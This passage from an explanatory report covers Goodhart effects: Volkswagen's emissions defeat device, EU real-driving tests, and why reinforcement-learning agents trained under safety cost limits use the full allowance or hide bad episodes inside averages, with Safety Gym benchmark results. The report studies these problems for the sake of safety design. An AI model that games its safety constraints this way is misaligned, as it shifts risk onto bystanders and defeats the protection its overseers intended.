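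The defeat device comes closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people supposedly bred the snakes to collect the reward. In their model, an agent improves the measure by changing something the regulator had assumed was constant. European and American regulators had assumed that a car's controls would work the same way on the test rollers as on the road, and Volkswagen made them work differently.

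A laboratory reading well below the limit offers almost no protection against cheating. The two Volkswagens in the American study had readings at least 49 per cent below the limit, a wider margin than many cars that were not rigged for the test, and the worse of them emitted roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory figure on the road. Requiring a lower reading might even have made cheating more attractive by making honest compliance more expensive.

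### Testing on the road

In response, the EU has since September 2017 required makers to put cars through a real-driving emissions (RDE) test as well as the laboratory test. The RDE test usually involves about 90 minutes in ordinary traffic with PEMS on board. Regulators already used such equipment to check lorries and buses in service, with encouraging results. CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017) reported that 24 of the latest lorry and bus models emitted an average of about 210 mg/km of NOx, while Euro 6 diesel cars emitted about 500 mg/km despite being far lighter.

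Results on the road vary with traffic, weather and driving style, so regulators gave makers an allowance. A conformity factor is the ratio of a car's on-road emissions to the laboratory limit, and the rules set the highest ratio permitted:

permitted emissions on the road = conformity factor × laboratory limit

In the first phase the factor was 2.1, so a Euro 6 car could emit 168 mg/km on the road. That was only slightly below the Euro 5 laboratory limit of 180 mg/km, but less than a third of what the cars in the 2014 study emitted.

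The EU left the laboratory limit at 80 mg/km when it added the road test, so any sudden improvement probably came from the new testing. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues drove behind vehicles in Slovenia in 2011, 2017 and 2023 and sampled their exhaust. Diesel cars approved under the new procedure emitted a median of about 0.9 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, 86 per cent less than the roughly 7.1 grams from the Euro 6 cars just before them. For a car that burns 5 litres per 100 km, that is a drop from about 300 to just under 40 mg/km, or half the laboratory limit. Before the road tests, stricter limits had mainly affected the cleanest quarter of diesel cars and hardly changed the dirtiest quarter.

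The Slovenian sample covered only 256 vehicles of all kinds in 2023, each measured for about a minute and a half. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside readings of passenger cars from six European campaigns between 2021 and 2023. The newest diesels, in the Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d stages, emitted so little that many readings were indistinguishable from instrument noise.

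That is strong evidence of a large fall, but weaker evidence that every new car meets the emission limit. The detection limit ranged from about 1 gram per kilogram of fuel in Milan to 3.8 in Krakow. For the same car burning 5 litres per 100 km, 3.8 is nearly 160 mg/km, so a single reading in Krakow could not distinguish a car at the emission limit from one that emitted nothing. Yang and colleagues also describe each group by its most common level of emissions, which leaves out the few cars with broken or disabled controls. In Slovenia, the dirtiest tenth of diesel cars produced 29 per cent of the NOx from all diesel cars in 2023.

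Older cars remain a much larger problem. In 2025 the ICCT estimated that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still on the road in Europe and the United Kingdom. It cited an estimate that cars with suspected defeat devices would cause 205,000 premature deaths there between 2009 and 2050.

A conformity factor also gives carmakers a new number to aim for. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained in *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’* that the factor let them exceed the legal limit on the road although cleaner technology was available. The allowance is meant for variable conditions and imperfect instruments, but a carmaker can equally use it to save urea. If carmakers had designed for exactly 168 mg/km in normal driving, road emissions of 2.1 times the limit would have become permanent and lawful.

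The Slovenian cars were far below that level, most likely because the test conditions are unpredictable. A maker can't choose the traffic or the weather, so it has to prepare for the hardest trip the rules allow, and an easier trip then produces much less NOx. Makers also had to fit equipment that works in a wider range of conditions, as Farren (2025) notes in *Highly disaggregated particulate and gaseous vehicle emission factors*. Once this equipment is installed, leaving it running may cost little.

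A road test trip counts only if its speeds, temperature and climbs fall within set ranges, so emissions can rise outside them. Owners can also defeat the controls after a vehicle has passed. Some lorry operators fit emulators, which send false signals so that the vehicle keeps running without urea, saving them up to €2,700 a year. The maker's approval test can't detect emulators fitted later, but roadside measurements can help inspectors find the vehicles that use them.

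## Why an agent trained under a cost limit spends all of it

Most carmakers left some margin in the laboratory test, but an agent trained under a cost limit has no reason to leave any unless its designers give it one. If the agent could earn more reward, J_r, by letting its cost, J_c, exceed the limit d, the best policy that respects the limit has a cost of exactly d. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in a few lines in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They regard slack, the unused part of the limit, as a loss because the agent could usually have turned it into reward.

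### Three routes for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow, medium or fast route. Its reward is the number of parcels it delivers in an hour, and its cost is the number of near misses with pedestrians.

| Route | Near misses per hour | Parcels per hour |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.1 | 10 |
| M | 0.2 | 13 |
| F | 0.9 | 14 |

The designers set d at 0.5 near misses an hour. F alone breaks the limit, and M alone leaves a slack of 0.3. But the robot can change route from hour to hour, and the limit applies only to its average. If it spends a share p of its time on F and the rest on M, then

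cost = 0.2 + 0.7p

reward = 13 + p

The reward rises with p, so the robot should use F as much as the limit allows. The cost reaches 0.5 when p is 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent, and the robot then delivers about 13.43 parcels an hour. No mix that includes S does better. For example, splitting the time equally between S and F also produces 0.5 near misses an hour but delivers only 12 parcels.

The best permitted mix has 2.5 times as many near misses as M alone and delivers about 3 per cent more parcels. Over a thousand hours, that is 300 extra near misses for about 430 extra parcels. A manager who saw those figures might well prefer M, but the robot's instructions give it no reason to.

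The same thing happens at other limits.

| Limit | Best mix | Near misses per hour | Parcels per hour | Extra parcels per extra near miss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% S, 50% M | 0.15 | 11.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 86% M, 14% F | 0.3 | 13.14 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 57% M, 43% F | 0.5 | 13.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 14% M, 86% F | 0.8 | 13.86 | 1.43 |
| 1.2 | F only | 0.9 | 14 | 0 |

The robot uses less than its full limit only when the limit is above 0.9, the cost of the fastest route. The last column gives the multiplier, λ, which is the reward the robot would gain for each unit the designers added to the limit. At a limit of 0.5, λ is 1/0.7, or about 1.43 parcels per near miss.

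### The proof

Fan and colleagues assume that the task has finitely many situations and actions, that the agent may choose at random between actions, and that at least one policy satisfies the limit. They prove that if every policy that maximises reward alone exceeds the limit d, then every policy that maximises reward within the limit has a cost of exactly d.

The proof depends on being able to average two policies. A policy's occupancy measure lists the share of time the agent spends in each combination of situation and action, giving more weight to earlier steps if the designers discount the future. The agent's reward is proportional to the sum of each share multiplied by the reward for that combination, and its cost works the same way. For any average of two policies' lists, there is a policy that has that list, and its reward and cost are the same averages of the two originals. The simplest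 example is an agent that tosses a coin before it starts and then follows one policy or the other throughout.

Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that a best permitted policy π* has slack, so that J_c(π*) < d. Let π_r be a policy that earns the most reward when there is no limit. By assumption, its cost is above d. π_r must also earn strictly more reward than π*. If the two earned the same, π* would maximise reward without the limit while still satisfying it, and the theorem assumes that no policy does both.

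Give π_r a weight w and π* a weight 1 − w. The reward of the mixture is

(1 − w) J_r(π*) + w J_r(π_r)

which is greater than J_r(π*) for any w above zero. Its cost is

(1 − w) J_c(π*) + w J_c(π_r)

which stays at or below d as long as

w ≤ (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*))

The top of this fraction is the slack, and both the top and the bottom are positive. So some small share of π_r always fits within the limit and raises the reward. But we assumed π* was the best permitted policy, so it can't have had any slack.

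For the delivery robot on M, the fraction is 0.3/0.7, the same 43 per cent as before. If the robot started on S, it could mix in F for up to half the time and raise its reward from 10 to 12, which is still worse than M alone. The proof shows that a policy with slack can't be the best one, but it doesn't generally show which policy is best.

Fan and colleagues credit the underlying view to Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). In terms of occupancy measures, the problem is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and without a cost limit the best policy lies at a corner. The limit cuts away part of the solid. If the cut removes every policy that was previously best, the new best policies all lie on the cut surface, where cost equals d.

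Beutler and Ross (1985) proved an even earlier form of the result in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. They studied systems such as computer networks, in which an operator might limit how often the system crashes. They assumed that every policy that was optimal without the limit would break it, and that some policy satisfied it with room to spare. Under these assumptions, at least one optimal policy reaches the limit exactly, if necessary by tossing a biased coin at each step to choose between two fixed policies. Fan and colleagues' version is stronger in one respect, because it covers every optimal policy.

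### How the multiplier removes the reason for caution

Designers can seldom solve the linear program directly, because most tasks have too many situations and nobody knows exactly how the agent's actions affect what happens next. Many use a Lagrangian method instead. They train the agent to maximise

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

so that every unit of cost reduces the agent's score by λ. They adjust λ as training goes on:

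new λ = old λ + step × (J_c(π) − d), or zero if that is negative

The multiplier rises while cost is above the limit and falls while cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" and notes that it can fall once the policy is safely conservative.

The delivery robot chooses whichever route has the highest reward after subtracting λ for each near miss. It chooses F when λ is below 1.43 and M when λ is between 1.43 and 30. It would choose S only if λ rose above 30.

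Suppose the designers start with λ at zero, use a step of 0.5, and let the robot find its best route in each round before they change λ. At first there is no penalty for near misses, so the robot takes F. F's cost of 0.9 is 0.4 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 a round. The robot stays on F for eight rounds, until λ reaches 1.6 and M becomes the better choice. M's cost is 0.3 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.15 a round, and after two rounds the robot goes back to F. It then repeats a cycle of seven rounds, four on M and three on F. Its average cost over the cycle is 0.5, and it uses F three sevenths of the time, or about 43 per cent, the same share as in the best mix.

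The robot therefore has a good reason to prefer M only while λ is high, and choosing M makes λ fall. The designers' update removes the penalty in response to the very caution that the penalty produced. At the optimum, the multiplier and the slack satisfy

λ (J_c(π) − d) = 0

so either the cost is exactly d or the price of cost is zero. An agent that ends training with slack has no remaining penalty to keep it there.

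Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out to reduce the swings in cost, because agents often break the limit while λ is catching up. They likened the standard update to integral control, in which a controller responds to the total of past errors. A thermostat built this way would keep heating a room for some time after it was warm enough. Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to the present error and to how fast the cost is changing. They described the cost limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain". A setpoint is the value a controller tries to hold, so in this report's terms they had made the limit a target. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also attributes the swings to λ's delay, and proposes estimating disturbances as they happen.

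A more exact multiplier doesn't give the agent a reason to stay below the limit either. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) derived the ideal λ for a fixed policy, which is zero whenever cost is below d and jumps to the highest allowed value as soon as cost is above d. The usual way of smoothing this jump still leaves λ at zero for any cost up to d. Yu and colleagues' own method can begin penalizing cost earlier, because it also counts the costs of individual runs and gives more weight to runs that score well. But it is meant to keep the agent steady, and they show that with suitable settings it converges to the ordinary optimum, where cost equals d.

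The same mechanism can train language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a helpfulness score as the reward and a harmfulness score as the cost. The multiplier rose while the model's cost was above the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it. With a looser threshold, the model became more helpful but also more harmful.

λ depends on the limit and on which routes are available, so it does not measure how bad a near miss is. At a limit of 0.5, the robot behaves as though avoiding one near miss were worth 1.43 parcels, and at a limit of 0.15 as though it were worth 30, even though near misses are equally dangerous in both cases. The NRC's $5,200 per person-rem, by contrast, is meant to express what avoiding a dose is worth.

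A multiplier of zero is also easy to misread as a sign of safety. A delivery robot that has 0.9 near misses an hour under a limit of 1.2 has a multiplier of zero. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, uses a separate multiplier for each situation and labels zero as "Safe (inactive constraint)", which is reasonable if real danger begins at the limit.

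### When the agent stops short of the limit

The theorem doesn't apply if the limit isn't binding. Under a limit of 1.2, the delivery robot stops at 0.9 near misses because no route is faster than F, much as the robot in the crowded warehouse stopped at 10 collisions. Neither robot stays below its limit out of caution. If a fourth route also delivered 14 parcels an hour but caused only 0.3 near misses, the delivery robot would have no reason to choose it over F.

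An agent may also leave part of its allowance unused because safer behavior earns more reward. Suppose each near miss delayed the robot long enough to lose two deliveries. M would then deliver 12.6 parcels an hour and F only 12.2, so the robot would choose M even without a limit. Designers can't count on this, since the robot has to lose at least 1.43 deliveries per near miss for its choice to change. If it lost only one, F would still deliver more than M and the robot would still use the whole allowance.

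Fan and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with slack can use some of it to gain reward if small policy changes that raise cost also tend to raise reward. On M, for example, the delivery robot could use half its slack of 0.3 to gain 0.15 × 1.43, or about 0.21 parcels an hour. If the changes that raise cost lower reward instead, using the slack makes the agent worse at its task, so Fan and colleagues do not claim that every policy with slack is losing reward.

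The agent may also be unable to follow the best policy. If the delivery robot had to pick one route and stay on it, F would be forbidden and M would be the best choice left, with a slack of 0.3. Most modern agents use neural networks that can represent only some policies. Fan and colleagues say the theorem holds for these agents only if the network can match the best permitted reward.

In a large task this restriction may leave little slack. Beutler and Ross later showed that under a single limit the agent never has to choose at random in more than one situation. With several limits, it needs to do so in at most as many situations as there are limits, according to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards. An agent that can't randomise could copy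 the best policy everywhere else and take the safer action in that one situation. It would then leave unused only the part of the limit that the random choice would have used, which may be very small if the situation is rare. The delivery robot has a large slack because it makes only one choice.

Training can also stop before the agent reaches the optimum. If designers stopped the cycle above after the tenth round, the robot would always take M, at 0.2 near misses an hour. If they stopped one round later, it would always take F, at 0.9. According to the textbook, a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative, and Fan and colleagues find that standard methods often settle below the limit. The slack is then a by-product of the training method, and a better algorithm or more training could remove it without anyone deciding that the agent should take more risk.

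### An average can hide bad episodes

The limit applies to expected cost, so an agent can offset a very bad episode with many harmless ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple task. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If expected damage may not exceed c, an optimal policy is to go left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step.

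With a limit of 5, that probability is five sixths. The average damage is exactly 5, but the damage in a single episode varies a great deal:

| Damage in one episode | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| More than 5 | 33% |
| 10 or more | 16% |
| 20 or more | 2.6% |

An agent that went left exactly five times and then right would earn the same average reward and do the same average damage, without any of the worst episodes. A limit on expected cost gives the designers no way to prefer that agent. Damage of 20 might mean a wrecked machine and damage of 5 a few scratches, but one wreck and three clean episodes have the same average damage as four episodes of scratches.

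Trained agents can have the same problem. In *Saute RL* (2022), an agent trained with Stooke and colleagues' method had an average cost of about 14 in a driving task, but the worst 1 per cent of its training episodes each had a cost of 83 or more.

The limit also averages risk across places and situations. A company with seven delivery robots could meet it by sending four along M and three along F all day. The fleet would average 0.5 near misses per robot-hour, but the robots on F would each cause 0.9, and pedestrians there would bear that higher risk. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a single limit pools the risk from every situation and so can't guarantee safety in any particular one. Radiation planners faced a similar problem with collective dose, where an acceptable total could hide high doses to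 a few people.

Castellano and colleagues propose requiring that damage never exceed the limit in any episode. The agent tracks how much damage it may still do, which they call its remaining budget. This requirement rules out the episodes with damage of 10 or 20. In their example, though, the optimal policy under a limit of 5 is to go left five times and then right, so the agent does exactly 5 units of damage every time. This stricter kind of limit prevents bad luck from pushing damage above the limit, but it still gives the agent no reason to do less damage than the limit allows.

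### Is slack lost reward?

Fan and colleagues consider an agent too conservative if it settles well below a binding limit, and they designed their training method to correct this. One part of each training step raises the reward without changing the cost, at least for small steps. The other part moves the cost towards the limit, d, lowering it if the agent is over and raising it if the agent is under. An ordinary multiplier can't push the cost up in this way because it can't go below zero, and once it reaches zero, extra slack has no effect on training.

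They also propose a new measure of success, the distance between an agent's cost and the limit, where smaller is better. Under a limit of 25 collisions, a robot that had 20 would score the same as one that had 30. Fan and colleagues also report the cost itself, where lower is better, so a reader can tell the two robots apart. They add that the distance isn't always a good guide to lost reward. On a standard navigation task, their method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the two methods it was compared with.

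The upward push could do harm where the limit isn't binding. Fan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an exact version of their method brings the cost to d from above or below, and the proof doesn't require the extra cost to bring any reward. If those conditions held in the crowded warehouse, the method would push the robot from 10 collisions towards 25 even though it would deliver no more parcels. They intend the method for problems where the limit binds, but designers may not know in advance whether it will bind in theirs.

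Their view of slack is right if d already accounts for everything the designers care about besides reward, as some limits do. Beutler and Ross mention limits on the throughput of part of a system and on the use of a specialised component. Such capacity is often worth nothing if nobody uses it, so leaving it idle wastes it. The mathematics is the same when the cost is a collision, but other people still benefit from every collision the agent avoids.

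Designers might answer that they chose d as the best compromise between avoiding collisions and earning reward. The language-model study chose its threshold in roughly this way, for a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the designers did choose d like this, an agent that stayed below the limit would be more cautious than they wanted.

The delivery robot's limit of 0.5 is unlikely to have come from such a comparison. If avoiding a near miss is worth less than 1.43 parcels, F all the time is best, and the limit should be at least 0.9. If it is worth between 1.43 and 30 parcels, M is best, and the limit should be 0.2. A limit of 0.5 is the best compromise only if each additional near miss is worse than the last, or if avoiding one is worth exactly 1.43 parcels, which makes every mix of M and F equally good. Otherwise 0.5 makes more sense as the most the designers would tolerate.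 They would then probably prefer M, and to get it they would have to add something to the robot's objective, such as a penalty for near misses below the limit.

Using the whole allowance also assumes that d and the cost are accurate. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, let the user set d as a safety threshold that depends on the application. To make d easier to choose, they assign a cost of 1 when the agent breaks a safety requirement, which also ends the episode, so d is close to a permitted probability of failure. But they discount later failures, so if the discount is 1 per cent a step, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a failure. If all the failures came that late, an agent could fail in 2.7 per cent of episodes and still meet a limit of 0.01, which a designer might have read as a 1 per cent chance of failure.

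Stooke and colleagues say that designers might accept some violations in return for more reward because a limit may already include a safety margin. An agent that uses all of d has some protection against error only if d includes such a margin. Without one, even a small underestimate of the risk puts the agent over the limit. If the designers' simulator underestimates near misses by a fifth, a rate of 0.5 an hour in the simulator means 0.625 on the street. The robot that mixes M and F would then break the limit on the street, while a robot that stayed on M would have 0.25 near misses an hour, half the limit.

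## What trained agents do with a cost limit

The proof that an agent does best by using its whole cost limit applies to a perfectly trained agent. Real training is noisy and often stops early, so researchers have to run agents to see how much of the limit they use. In the standard navigation tests, agents trained under a limit of 25 rarely finish close to it. About half finish well above it, and many of those that finish well below it have learned the task badly.

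### The robots and their costs

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for testing whether agents can learn while respecting safety limits. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots: Point, which only turns and moves forwards or backwards, the wheeled Car, and the four-legged Doggo. The robot must reach a series of marked places, press the right buttons or push a box to a goal. Depending on the task, it must also avoid danger areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout of these hazards changes in every episode.

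An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does something unsafe adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode, so on average the robot may be unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time. They regarded the limit as the designer's choice, not as part of the tasks, but 25 has become customary.

The count doesn't reflect how the unsafe steps are distributed. A robot that sits in a danger area for 25 steps in a row has the same cost as one that clips the edge of 25 areas for one step each. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes a measure of severity based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

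*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tasks on newer software and added more robots. It also introduced speed tasks, in which a robot earns reward by running but must stay within a speed limit.

### Where the agents finish

In the 2019 tests, Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 tasks with three random seeds each (a seed fixes the chance events in a training run). They compared Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on cost during training, with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at every update. On average, CPO agents exceeded the limit by 59 per cent as much as agents trained without one, and earned 78 per cent as much reward. The Lagrangian agents exceeded it by only 2 to 3 per cent as much, but earned just 24 to 33 per cent as much reward. CPO is meant to keep agents within the limit, and Ray and colleagues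 attributed its excess to approximation errors in its updates.

Later tests give final costs for individual tasks. The table shows these costs for a task in which Point drives to a series of goals around danger areas. The table's second source is *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page from the OmniSafe software library, whose example script runs five seeds. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms that change the policy in small steps.

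| Method | Final cost, Ji and colleagues | Final cost and spread, OmniSafe | Reward, OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no limit | 48.3 | 55.7 ± 35.6 | 25.4 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 37.5 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 13.0 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 22.8 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Lagrangian PPO with terms to damp the swings | 26.3 | 25.7 ± 7.8 | 8.4 |
| CPO | 27.5 | 28.8 ± 7.8 | 20.5 |
| PCPO, a projection-based relative of CPO | 20.5 | 23.0 ± 6.6 | 18.6 |

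On this simple task, most of the agents with a cost limit finish within about 5 of it, roughly as the theorem predicts. But results can vary widely even when their average is near 25. For Lagrangian PPO in OmniSafe, the spread is larger than the average, and since cost can't be negative, some results must have been far above the limit.

How closely agents keep to the limit also depends on the software. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on this task, and the agents finished at 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit. An engineer who reads that CPO roughly respects a limit of 25 may therefore install a version whose agents finish at about twice that limit.

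Agents' final costs vary much more widely around the limit on harder tasks. Ji and colleagues report 160 results, from eight cost-limited methods on 20 navigation tasks. The final cost was more than 10 per cent above the limit in 77 of them, more than 10 per cent below it in 64, and within 10 per cent of it in only 19. Lagrangian PPO exceeded the limit on 6 of the 20 tasks, while Lagrangian TRPO and CPO each exceeded it on 12.

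This is weak support for the simple claim that agents settle at the limit, but it should still worry anyone who relies on the limit for protection. A designer who could tolerate a cost of at most 25 would have to reject about half of these agents.

### Why some agents stop short

None of the eight methods is designed to push the cost below the limit, so any slack is a by-product of training. When Ant, another legged robot, was trained to push a box without a limit, it finished at 1.9 times the permitted cost. All eight methods brought the cost almost to zero, but the best of them earned only 33 per cent of the reward earned by the agent trained without a limit.

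The mixing argument from the proof shows how much reward the limited agents missed. If the designers tossed a coin before each episode to choose between the unlimited agent and the best limited one, the average cost would be 95 per cent of the limit and the reward would double to about 67 per cent of the unlimited agent's. A designer might well refuse this mixture, because half the episodes would cost nearly twice the limit. But by the standard the agents were trained on, it is far better than anything the eight methods found.

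In the speed tasks, the agents usually finish below the cost limit, but they lose much less reward by doing so. Of 48 results, 39 were more than 10 per cent below the limit. On one of these tasks, Lagrangian PPO finished at zero cost with 44 per cent of the unlimited agent's reward. The unlimited agent had a cost of about 920, so a mixture of the two agents could use it only 2.7 per cent of the time without exceeding the limit. This would raise the reward only to about 45.5 per cent.

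Fan and colleagues' update pushes cost up when it is below the limit. On the task in the table, this update kept cost near the limit, while CRPO and ESPO settled well below it. CRPO raises reward when the agent is within the limit and lowers cost when it is not, and ESPO combines the two aims in a single step. Neither has a separate term that moves cost towards a chosen level, so the gap below the limit is a by-product here too.

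Fan and colleagues warn that one task can't establish a general ranking. Their comparison also leaves out the Lagrangian methods. In OmniSafe's tests of this task, Lagrangian TRPO finished only 2 below the limit without any upward push, so the push may add little on a task this easy.

### Credit for staying below the limit

How researchers score agents affects whether anyone tries to reduce cost below the limit. In 2019 Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that met the limit above any agent that broke it. Between two agents that met it and had trained for equally long, they ranked one higher if it had a lower cost over all of training and at least as much reward. They reasoned that the same amount of cost usually means the same amount of risk, so costs below the limit should count too.

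Elsewhere, the same paper defends the opposite view. It says that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer", and it treats the limit as that point. Its graphs label the limit as the "target value". The assumption that safety saturates at the limit suits a requirement such as keeping a motor below its rated temperature better than a count of unsafe steps.

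The results table in Ji and colleagues' paper follows the second view. It marks lower cost as better only above the limit, and highlights the compliant agent with the highest reward. A method that gave up a little reward to cut the cost from 24 to 5 would get no credit for the reduction, because both values are within the limit.

### Two ways to spend the allowance

An agent that faces the full limit from the start may learn to avoid danger by hardly moving. In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed this by giving the agent an extra allowance early in training. The allowance depends on situations where the agent has already exceeded its limit in that episode. It loosens the constraint if an update would steer the agent away from those situations and tightens it if the update would lead to more of them.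 This adjustment shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

Xu and colleagues tested this on four tasks with several seeds. Early in training, the extra allowance was much larger than the limit. A simulated drone learning to fly in a circle at first had about the same reward and cost as an agent with no limit, and then its cost fell gradually to the limit. By the end of training, the agents had met the limit on each task or come very close to it, and they earned as much reward as the best of the limited agents they were compared with, or more.

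Results on Doggo, one of the four tasks, support this explanation of why agents stop short. Doggo's limit was set near the cost an agent would incur without a limit, so it should hardly have affected training. Some of the standard methods still did much worse than the unlimited agent, while the agent with the extra allowance did about as well as the unlimited one.

The agents still incur the extra cost while they learn. Their early mistakes hurt nobody in a simulator, but a real drone making them in flight could hurt someone. Ray and colleagues' measure averages cost over all of training, so it would include these mistakes, which a comparison of final costs leaves out.

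A limit can also guide an agent's choices after training. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, any one of which may cause a crash. He therefore adds a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The highest cost it permits for the next action is

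permitted cost = remaining budget / remaining steps

and the shield lowers this further when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the agent proposes anything costlier, the shield substitutes a safer action.

With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the permitted cost starts at 0.025 per step. Under Tomashevskiy's formula, the shield tightens only if an action turns out costlier than the shield allowed, although Tomashevskiy says it tightens as the agent uses up the budget. An agent that always obeys the shield uses no more than an equal share of the remaining budget on each step, so the share left for each later step can't fall, and it rises if the agent uses less. After 500 steps at no cost, the permitted cost is 0.05, and if the agent reaches the last 25 steps without incurring any cost, it is 1.

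On Safety Gym's scale, where an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the shield would then allow the robot to be unsafe on all 25 of those steps, unless the traffic adjustment prevented it. The effect may be smaller in Tomashevskiy's tests, because his cost is graded and based mainly on closeness to other vehicles. But the formula carries unused allowance forward, much as the NRC's proposed extension does for radiation workers, so it can permit the kind of isolated unsafe action he set out to prevent.

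He tested the shield in four driving simulations, where it cut the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The comparison was with the same agent without a shield or a budget, so it shows that checking actions helps but doesn't test his argument about agents that meet their budget. The figures also need checking. For merging in the most changeable traffic, he gives the shielded agent a collision rate of 0.0198, a score for risky closeness of 0.0198 and a minimum distance of 19.80, all with a standard deviation of 0.007. Other digits recur in the same way, which suggests a copying error.

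A simpler rule ends the episode when the agent uses up its allowance. OmniSafe includes two methods that stop episodes early, apparently on this rule. In 10 of their 16 navigation results, the final cost was exactly 25.00 with no spread, so the agents seem to have used the whole allowance every time. On one of these tasks, where the Car agent presses buttons, the two methods earned rewards of about 4.4, while no other method with a cost limit earned more than 1.5.

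### Estimation error at the edge

Engineers estimate an agent's average cost by running it for a number of episodes. The estimate has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If the limit is 25 and they measure an average of 25 with a standard error of 3, there is roughly an even chance that the agent's real average cost is over the limit.

To hold that chance to 5 per cent, they need a lower measurement. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in one direction 5 per cent of the time, so they should aim for

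25 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 20

This assumes that the errors are normally distributed, that the measurement is right on average, and that the engineers had no earlier reason to expect one cost more than another. It also assumes that they did not pick the agent because of its measurement and that the agent will operate in the conditions they tested.

A standard error of 3 is realistic, because ten independent evaluations with the spread that OmniSafe reports for Lagrangian TRPO would give about 2.7. Engineers can use more of the limit by testing for longer, but halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes and only lets them aim for 22.5 instead of 20.

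The OmniSafe results also give a rough estimate of the reward lost by keeping the margin. When a limit of 25 was imposed, TRPO agents lost about 0.38 units of reward for each unit of cost they avoided. At that rate, aiming for 20 instead of 25 would lose about 1.9 units of reward, a tenth of what Lagrangian TRPO earned. The true loss may be larger, because each further reduction in cost tends to require a bigger sacrifice, as it did for the delivery robot.

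A margin of this size covers only chance errors. Fan and colleagues' update relies on a running estimate of cost that combines a neural network's prediction with recent results. They describe the estimate as a heuristic and do not claim it is right on average. If the estimate were consistently 3 too low, the update would hold the real cost at about 28, and longer testing with the same estimate would not reveal the problem.

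Choosing between agents adds another error. Suppose engineers have five agents, and the ones with higher real costs earn more reward. They measure each agent's cost with a standard error of 3, reject any agent whose measured cost is above 25, and choose the one with the highest reward from the rest.

| Real cost | Chance of passing | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 98% | 6% |
| 22 | 84% | 35% |
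| 25 | 50% | 41% |
| 28 | 16% | 16% |
| 31 | 2% | 2% |

The engineers choose an agent that breaks the limit 18 per cent of the time. An agent with a real cost of 28 passes only if its measured cost is at least 3 too low, but if it passes, its high reward makes it likely to be chosen. On average, the chosen agent has a measured cost of about 22.0 and a real cost of about 24.2. This is regressional Goodhart's law, made worse because the agents with the most reward are also the most dangerous.

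If the engineers accept only agents that measure 20 or less, the chance of choosing one that breaks the limit falls to about 0.4 per cent, but about a quarter of the time no agent passes and they have to train more. They can also measure the chosen agent again on fresh episodes, since the luck that helped it pass the first test won't carry over to the second. But if it fails and they retest others until one passes, the same bias returns.

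Testing an agent on new episodes from the same simulator doesn't show how it will behave when conditions change. Tomashevskiy also varied the traffic density and the way vehicles interacted. If his figures are right, the shielded agent's average collision rate rose from 0.15 per cent in steady conditions to 1.0 per cent in the most changeable ones. The unshielded agent's rate rose only from 7.5 to 8.2 per cent, so the shielded agent was still much safer. But if a designer had set a limit of 0.5 per cent and measured the shielded agent in steady traffic, it would have seemed well within the limit, and its collision rate would then have been twice the limit in the most changeable traffic.

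## Writing the duty to go below the limit into an agent's objective

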